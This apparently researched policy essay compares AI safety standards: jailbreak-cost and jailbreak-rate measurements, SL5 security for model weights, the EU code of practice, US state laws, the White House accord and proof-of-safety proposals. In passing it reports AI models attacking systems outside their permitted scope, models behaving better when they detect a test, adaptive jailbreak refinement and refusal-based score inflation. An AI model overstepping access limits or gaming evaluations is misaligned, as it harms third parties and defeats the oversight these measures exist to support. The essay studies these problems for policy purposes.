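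FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measured the cost of jailbreaking in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no universal jailbreak with an estimated cost below $14,000. That is a large difference between products on sale at the same time, though $14,000 would not deter a well-funded group.

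Alongside these results, FAR.AI published a "Minimal Standard" that companies could meet now, because it consists entirely of defences that some developers already use. Since the weakest models lag so far behind the strongest, getting every company to adopt these defences might prevent more harm in the short run than a standard that only the leaders would attempt.

The latest figures come from the security company Gray Swan, which estimates the chance that one attempt will break a model's safeguards. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put this at 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates look low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

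1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. Even at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent per attempt, AILuminate's limit for "Excellent", the chance would be 5 per cent. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from failures, which raises the chance of success, and a company can close a suspicious account after the first few attempts, which lowers it.

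"No jailbreak works" is a poor pass mark because every product fails it, so it doesn't help buyers compare them. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed rating each jailbreak by severity, much as security staff rate software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the rating would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A developer could then show progress by making the remaining jailbreaks narrower and harder to use.

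Before an AI model is released, outsiders can test it only if the company lets them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September 2026 that the two companies would not give AISI access to new models. AISI had still examined GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. But a government tester that needs a company's permission is in a weaker position than EPA was with carmakers, who could not sell a car until it had been certified.

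### A plan for SL5

RAND judged in 2024 that Security Level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible, and it did not ask anyone to meet the standard. People have mostly responded by trying to work out what meeting it would involve. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, hosts a task force with working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and staff, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

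The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues contains 43 requirements. They extend an existing US government catalogue of security controls, so a company's security staff would find much of the format familiar. The standard centres on a network with no connection to the outside world, on which the company would develop, train and use its models. The network's most heavily protected areas would hold the model weights. The network could link several sites over encrypted lines, but every site, even a small office in San Francisco, would have to meet the whole standard.

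A network cut off from the internet cannot serve customers directly, so a developer would need another way to serve the models it sells. Any copy of the weights kept outside that network would be easier to steal. SL5 would therefore suit a powerful model used only for a company's own research better than one with millions of users.

The first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to arrange. The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 in the coming years and to put it into effect within six months of deciding that they need it. This is a sensible way to handle a distant standard, because companies can put off the full inconvenience as long as they avoid choices now, such as the wrong kind of data centre, that would rule SL5 out later.

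Six months may still be too slow. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after warning that the model might have reached the company's highest hacking threshold. A company that waited for a similar warning before switching on SL5 would have to hold the model back for months, a kind of delay Karnofsky thought Anthropic would not accept.

The SL5 Task Force still does not know whether the chips its draft requires will be available in time, or whether a system can reliably verify that a chip is running only approved work during training and research. It also has not decided whether the protected areas must be in a different rack, room or building from other equipment.

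AI companies are moving toward this standard but have not committed to meeting it. The newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes their security teams as trying to improve protection without slowing development. Anthropic, for example, had built only test versions of isolated networks by October 2026. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so those weights do not need protection from theft.

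RAND's description of SL5 has led to a draft, some prototypes and a target date of 2028 or 2029. That is more than most ignored standards lead to, but no company has yet accepted the burdens of working under SL5.

### Why tests of ability fell faster

AI developers have quickly met very hard targets for what their systems can do. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. Benjamin Todd, who forecasts AI progress, had predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of them by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), he reported that models had reached 94 per cent by September.

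AISI offers a closer comparison, because it tests both abilities and safeguards. In its trends report, models attacking a practice computer network usually managed only the easiest early step. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2026, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest practice network to date in the first round of testing.

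Some of the contrast comes from where people set the pass mark. A model that solves 94 per cent of FrontierMath gets 6 per cent wrong, and commentators reasonably treat the test as nearly finished. A chatbot with 6 per cent violating replies would be at 60 times the limit for "Excellent". GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards stop 98.6 per cent of single attempts, which would look close to perfect on a mathematics test. Safety tests need a stricter pass mark because one useful answer about a chemical weapon can do lasting harm, but the last few per cent are usually the hardest to gain.

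Commercial reward explains much of the rest. Customers pay for models that can write software or solve problems, and they complain about models that refuse harmless requests. AISI found that a model's general ability accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted attack, and concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much work a company puts into them. The gap between 10 minutes and five hours on a single model supports this, because the developer and attackers were the same and the main difference was how hard the company had tried to protect each subject. However, biological weapons are also easier to block than some other subjects, because fewer people have innocent reasons to ask about them. Better general training raises scores in mathematics and hacking at once, but companies have to build safeguards for each purpose.

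More money would probably bring Grok's safeguards closer to Claude's. It is less clear that money alone would produce a chatbot nobody can jailbreak, since AISI also jailbroke the systems companies had spent the most on.

Ease of measurement matters most for SL5, which nobody can test realistically. By contrast, a computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem in moments, so a developer can train a model on huge numbers of problems and see at once what works. Jailbreak resistance is also fairly easy to test, since Anthropic's automated system takes only a day or two. Poor measurement is therefore a weaker explanation for failures in jailbreak resistance.

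Jailbreaks differ from fixed tests, such as mathematics problems, because a person whose jailbreak fails will try something else. In a small study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the testing company PRISM Eval refined its prompts against a target model and raised their success rate from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds. Attackers also need to succeed only once. This makes AISI's hacking tests easier to pass, because the model is the attacker trying to break into a practice network. It makes AISI's safeguard tests harder, because the model's own safeguards are under attack.

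If attackers keep adapting, developers will have to keep updating their defenses to meet this bar, whereas engineers could meet the car emission limits once and then maintain them. Developers may do better to make attacks too difficult for most attackers and repair weaknesses quickly than to aim for a chatbot that never fails.

### Training for the test

A developer could also get a good grade by fitting its model to the test questions. MLCommons gives developers 12,000 practice prompts and asks them not to train on them. Its rules forbid a company from studying the hazard categories in order to make its chatbot selectively refuse those subjects. The company must sell the same system it submitted, with the same filters and instructions. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons also keeps its method for combining the judges' verdicts secret so that nobody can tailor a model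 to it.

These protections are stronger than those in place when carmakers reinforced only the side that IIHS tested. However, MLCommons relies partly on developers' own declarations, and it sells practice tests that developers can use to tune their models. A company can repeat such a test and keep whatever change raises the score, without training on the prompts. Testing a model over the internet also sends the private prompts to its developer's computers, where they could accidentally end up in later training data.

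Many safety tests measure overlapping traits. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight benchmarks and found that three traits explained most of the differences between models: how readily they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A developer could therefore improve its results on many tests at once by making its model refuse more often. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score, which reduces the computation needed for testing. The paper also warns that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and shows that statistical checks can catch simple cases of this.

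A model can even pass a safety test because it lacks the ability to give an unsafe answer. In a trial with pictures, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request. A more capable version might understand the request and answer it, which would lower its safety score.

A buyer would also learn little about an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself, from a top grade for conversation. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), researchers asked the model to complete a simulated security test, with its hacking filters switched off to see what it would attempt. It attacked targets outside the permitted area more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AILuminate would not detect this behaviour because it grades one reply at a time.

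## AI laws and official agreements

The AILuminate test and the SL5 draft are voluntary, but by the end of 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed safety laws for large AI developers. These laws mostly require developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they wrote and report serious incidents. None sets a measured level of safety that a model must reach.

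### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't specify how much testing or protection is enough, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice to fill in the details. The EU published the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late (Jackson, 2025, *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook*).

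Under the code's chapter on safety and security, each developer should write a safety framework, set its own limit on acceptable risk in advance, and hold back any model that exceeds it. Developers should also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the chapter as a set of "concrete state-of-the-art practices". The leading companies had already published frameworks covering much of this, so the main additions for them were the outside evaluations and the duty to report to a regulator.

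The drafters also narrowed the list of risks that every developer must assess. An early version included large-scale discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, made assessing it optional.

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, Euronews (2025) reported. None of the first signatories was Chinese, according to TechInformed. The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused to sign any of the code, claiming that it restricted innovation.

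Meta did not get an easier standard by refusing to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still convince the same regulator that it complies with the Act, and the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. With the forestry labels, by contrast, a timber company could choose a rival label with its own rules and auditors.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It supported AI safety, it explained, but considered the copyright rules an "over-reach" (as quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)). Only weeks earlier, xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card. If the safety chapter had demanded expensive changes, and xAI had expected the Commission to enforce them soon, it would have had good reason to object to that chapter too. Mistral signed the whole code but had still not published a safety framework by June 2026. It may have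 written one privately, because the code requires companies to send their frameworks to the regulator but not always to publish them.

### Standards that were not ready

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out by April 2025 what that meant in practice, but they missed the deadline.

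In November 2025 the Commission also proposed delaying the legal obligations, moving the main date from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date would be August 2028.

This delay is different from the postponements of the 1970 car limits. Carmakers knew from the start how many grams per mile they had to reach, but needed time to work out how. Companies selling high-risk AI may already have systems that are good enough, but they can't be sure until somebody defines "appropriate". They have little reason to start expensive work, since the final text might require something else. Many members of the standards committees work for companies that will have to comply, which gives those companies some influence over the content and timing of the rules.

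### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation.

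Leading developers had already published frameworks, but SB 53 made it illegal to break them. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates the law against ten principles on a four-level scale and gives it the top rating on none. Some of the low ratings concern matters the law never tried to cover, such as the ownership of training data. On safety, though, the analysis fairly criticizes the law for requiring companies to disclose their intentions but not to demonstrate what their safeguards can do.

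California had considered a much stricter law, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of some dangerous models, required outside audits and set up a dedicated board. Early versions also required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause or enable a catastrophe. Developers could not honestly have promised that for a very capable model, and lawmakers replaced the requirement with "reasonable care", which is closer to the ordinary law of negligence. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill in September 2024. A draft of SB 53 also required outside audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote.

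Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own policies, which gives it more reason to promise less and to remove promises it doesn't expect to keep. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. Karnofsky had been arguing for that change since February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law did not start it.

New York's RAISE Act also became weaker before it was final. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. These changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. New York kept a tougher reporting rule, which gives developers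 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028, a requirement California had rejected. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Some developers already let outsiders check their work, but on terms the developers choose. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed METR's October review. Illinois's audit requirement therefore goes beyond current practice, but meeting it doesn't require a technical breakthrough. The audits' value will depend on the standard auditors use. If they check only whether a company followed its own policy, a company with a vague policy can pass easily.

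### An accord with no penalty

The federal government has preferred voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use
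- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The leading companies already did some of this. OpenAI's board had had a safety committee since 2024, and Anthropic had promised in September to bring in outside evaluators. Following the accord would require bigger changes from a company like xAI, which had just received an F from the Future of Life Institute.

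The tech companies that signed a frontier AI safety accord with President Trump agreed to stop their models from hacking or getting into computer systems in unintended ways, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic had by then reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. Read literally, the clause sets a standard that no developer with a recently reported incident had met. But the accord sets no deadline for meeting it and no test of whether a company has done so.

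The accord carries no penalty either. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense, but that is a weak threat from a president who opposes new safety rules. The nuclear industry's inspection institute, by contrast, had the backing of a federal regulator that could shut down a plant.

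Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only a little over half of what companies had promised the White House from 2023 onwards, which gives some idea of what to expect from the accord. The accord's outside auditors could improve on that record, but they report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may not hear what they find.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but named no members. A separate federal process for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June, was confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), campaigners asked Trump to publish it. While it stays secret, outsiders can't judge whether the process is demanding, and they can't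 shame a company that falls short.

### Whether the law follows practice

Karnofsky argues for voluntary policies partly on the grounds that regulators more readily require what developers already do. The record so far fits this well. California and New York passed laws requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, which several had already done voluntarily. Neither state enacted a ban on releasing dangerous models, which would have taken the decision away from the companies.

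However, the measures that failed were also the ones that would have cost companies the most. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and they would probably have fought a release ban even if a few of their competitors had accepted one. Audits are a slightly better test. California dropped them in 2025 and Illinois required them in 2026, after outside reviews of developers' safety claims had become more common. Karnofsky would predict this, but the two states have different politicians, so one change is weak evidence.

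Critics reply that if the law follows voluntary practice, it can't require more than companies already do, so the companies decide how strict it can be. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He thinks a race for customers and investment among a few unrestrained companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, and notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive is proposing rules, is winning that race.

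SB 53 partly supports this objection. A developer can lower its own legal duty by revising its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker, so a careless competitor could also lower what the law requires of OpenAI.

But the states have gone beyond what companies were doing in 2023. New York shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois added audits. Developers are unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each state, so the strictest rule on a given point may become normal everywhere, and the next state can start from there. Legislators can also require much more than an industry already does, as Congress did with cars in 1970. Lawmakers can overcome the political tendency Karnofsky describes if voters are worried enough. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times cites, 73 per cent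 of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

A weak federal law could turn current practice into a ceiling if it stopped states from going further. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei argues that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz, usually a critic of Anthropic's policies, strongly agrees on both points. The second point matters because a court could then find a company negligent even if it had met every requirement of an outdated law.

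### Proof before release

Some proposals would legally require AI systems to meet a safety standard that none meets today. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that before releasing a model, developers should have to show that its risk of causing a catastrophe is below a stated level. Regulators set a similar requirement for nuclear power stations.

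One advantage of this approach is that the government doesn't need to prove that a model is dangerous, because the developer has to prove that it is safe. Lawmakers also don't have to choose a technical method, which might soon be out of date. And a company that wants to release a powerful model has a strong commercial reason to pay for safety research.

No company can meet such a standard for the most capable models today. Even Anthropic, which publishes more of its reasoning than most developers, did not give METR's reviewers enough evidence to confidently rule out misalignment.

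Testing alone could not provide the proof. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year. If the true chance in any year is p, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in n independent years of use is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in a million, a developer would need this to be no more than 0.05 when p is one in a million:

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This requires about 3 million years of use without a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers instead measure how often parts such as pumps and valves fail, then calculate how likely it is that enough of them fail together. If an accident requires two independent safety systems to fail, and each fails once in 1,000 times, both will fail once in a million times. AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. Copies of the same model may all fail in the same way, and a model that recognises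 a test may behave better during the test than afterwards.

Critics usually object that such a rule amounts to a ban. Supporters reply that if nobody can show that a model is safe enough, the ban reflects the state of the technology and ends as soon as somebody can. Drug regulators similarly refuse to approve untested drugs without banning medicine in general.

That reply is convincing in principle, but a government would still have to enforce the rule. The D.C. Circuit did not believe that EPA would ever stop the sale of most new cars, and companies could similarly doubt a threat to halt AI. The threat would be more credible if the rule applied only to new models more capable than existing ones. Developers could then keep selling what they already had, so enforcing the rule would limit their growth without shutting them down.

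A more serious difficulty is that experts may be unable to agree on the size of the risk. If a developer's experts estimate it at one in ten million and the regulator's experts estimate it at one in a hundred, neither side has a test to show who is right. A company would have an incentive to hire optimistic experts, much as EPA's staff chose an optimistic deterioration factor for their forecast.

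### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI far more capable than humans, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November the magazine *Reason* argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI, which would mean that existing products fail its standard.

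The case for a ban is that superintelligence could be dangerous before anyone releases it, so a check at release would come too late. The summer's incidents support part of this argument, because several involved models that companies were still testing. A ban also avoids the dispute about how to calculate a very small probability.

But a ban does less than Russell's rule to encourage safer technology. A developer that solves the safety problem may sell its model under Russell's rule, but would earn nothing from the solution under a permanent ban. Supporters of the ban could address this by stating what evidence would end it, but they would then again need a way to measure safety. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

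### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a federal law that would slow AI development but not stop it. He considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic has already taken some voluntary steps in the same direction.

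| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, with power to block release or training | Outside reviews without that power |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside each company with access like an employee's | METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
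| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing | No training or release of models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their abilities | Some releases paused; training of the next models delayed by at least six weeks |

The proposed law would therefore require more than Anthropic does on most of these points. The gap is widest for the speed limit, where the legal wait would be at least four times as long as Anthropic's 14 days. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that Anthropic's wait came weeks after the company said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. During the wait, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work.

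The fifth principle is closest to a technology-forcing standard. The law would hold back every model at a certain level of ability until a company had good enough safeguards for that level. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this to limiting the computing power available for AI research, because it gives companies an incentive to build safer technology. This approach could also reward early compliance, which the D.C. Circuit had feared would cost Ford money. As long as the government held firm, the first company to build the safeguards could sell its new model while its rivals waited.

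Much depends on who sets the thresholds and how. Anthropic revised its own definition of automated research twice in five months, and a law is harder to correct. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wants rules that suit itself. Some safety researchers complain instead that Anthropic's standards are too weak. Mowshowitz considers the company's practices "woefully inadequate", which implies that a law based on them would be inadequate too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's offices on the day of its stock-market debut to demand a ban on AI that improves itself.

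Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the delay was announced. That is only one morning's trading, but it is some evidence that investors don't always punish a company for holding a model back.

### When there is little time

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that companies will produce the kind of proof Russell wants. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), he considers structured, externally checkable arguments that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. Such an argument might, for example, have to show that the total risk over the company's lifetime was below 0.25 per cent.

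Greenblatt argues that if AI surpasses human experts within a few years, companies probably won't have these arguments ready. They would need much better security and a reliable way to rule out that a model is secretly working against them, and both could take longer than building the model. He also expects that companies would carry on without the arguments because their competitors would, and that governments probably wouldn't stop them. A year later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which fits that forecast.

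He concludes that safety researchers should put less effort into proving safety, which companies won't do in time, and more into easier measures that reduce the risk, even if much of it remains. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for jailbreaks has a similar purpose, since companies could adopt it now.

Greenblatt's forecast does not show that Russell's standard is wrong. A binding law would remove one of the reasons he gives, because companies would no longer have to fear that domestic rivals would ignore the standard, but it would not shorten the research. Lawmakers who want proof of safety would therefore have to accept a long delay, possibly of years, and maintain it under pressure from companies and foreign competitors. If they are not prepared to do that, a law that requires audits and better security now will probably reduce the risk more than a stricter one that they later suspend.
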